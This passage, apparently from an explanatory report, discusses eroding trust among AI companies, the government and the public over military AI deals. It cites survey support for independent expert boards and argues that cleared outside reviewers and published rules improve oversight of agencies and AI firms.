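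The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) blames a fraying social contract among AI companies, the government and the public. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that people should repair the democratic institutions that are supposed to control both companies and the government, rather than rely on a more ethical company. The public seems to lean that way. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each, while a quarter did not know. The 2025 Gallup and SCSP survey found majority support for independent expert testing.

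Outside reviewers are most valuable where secrecy is justified. An agency can't publish its targets or a list of unpatched software flaws, but it can show them to judges, inspectors or legislators with security clearances, who can then tell the public whether the agency is following its rules. Agencies have much less reason to hide the rules themselves. OpenAI probably lost some trust that weekend by publishing parts of its Pentagon agreement, but publication also exposed weaknesses in the surveillance wording that the company then had to fix.
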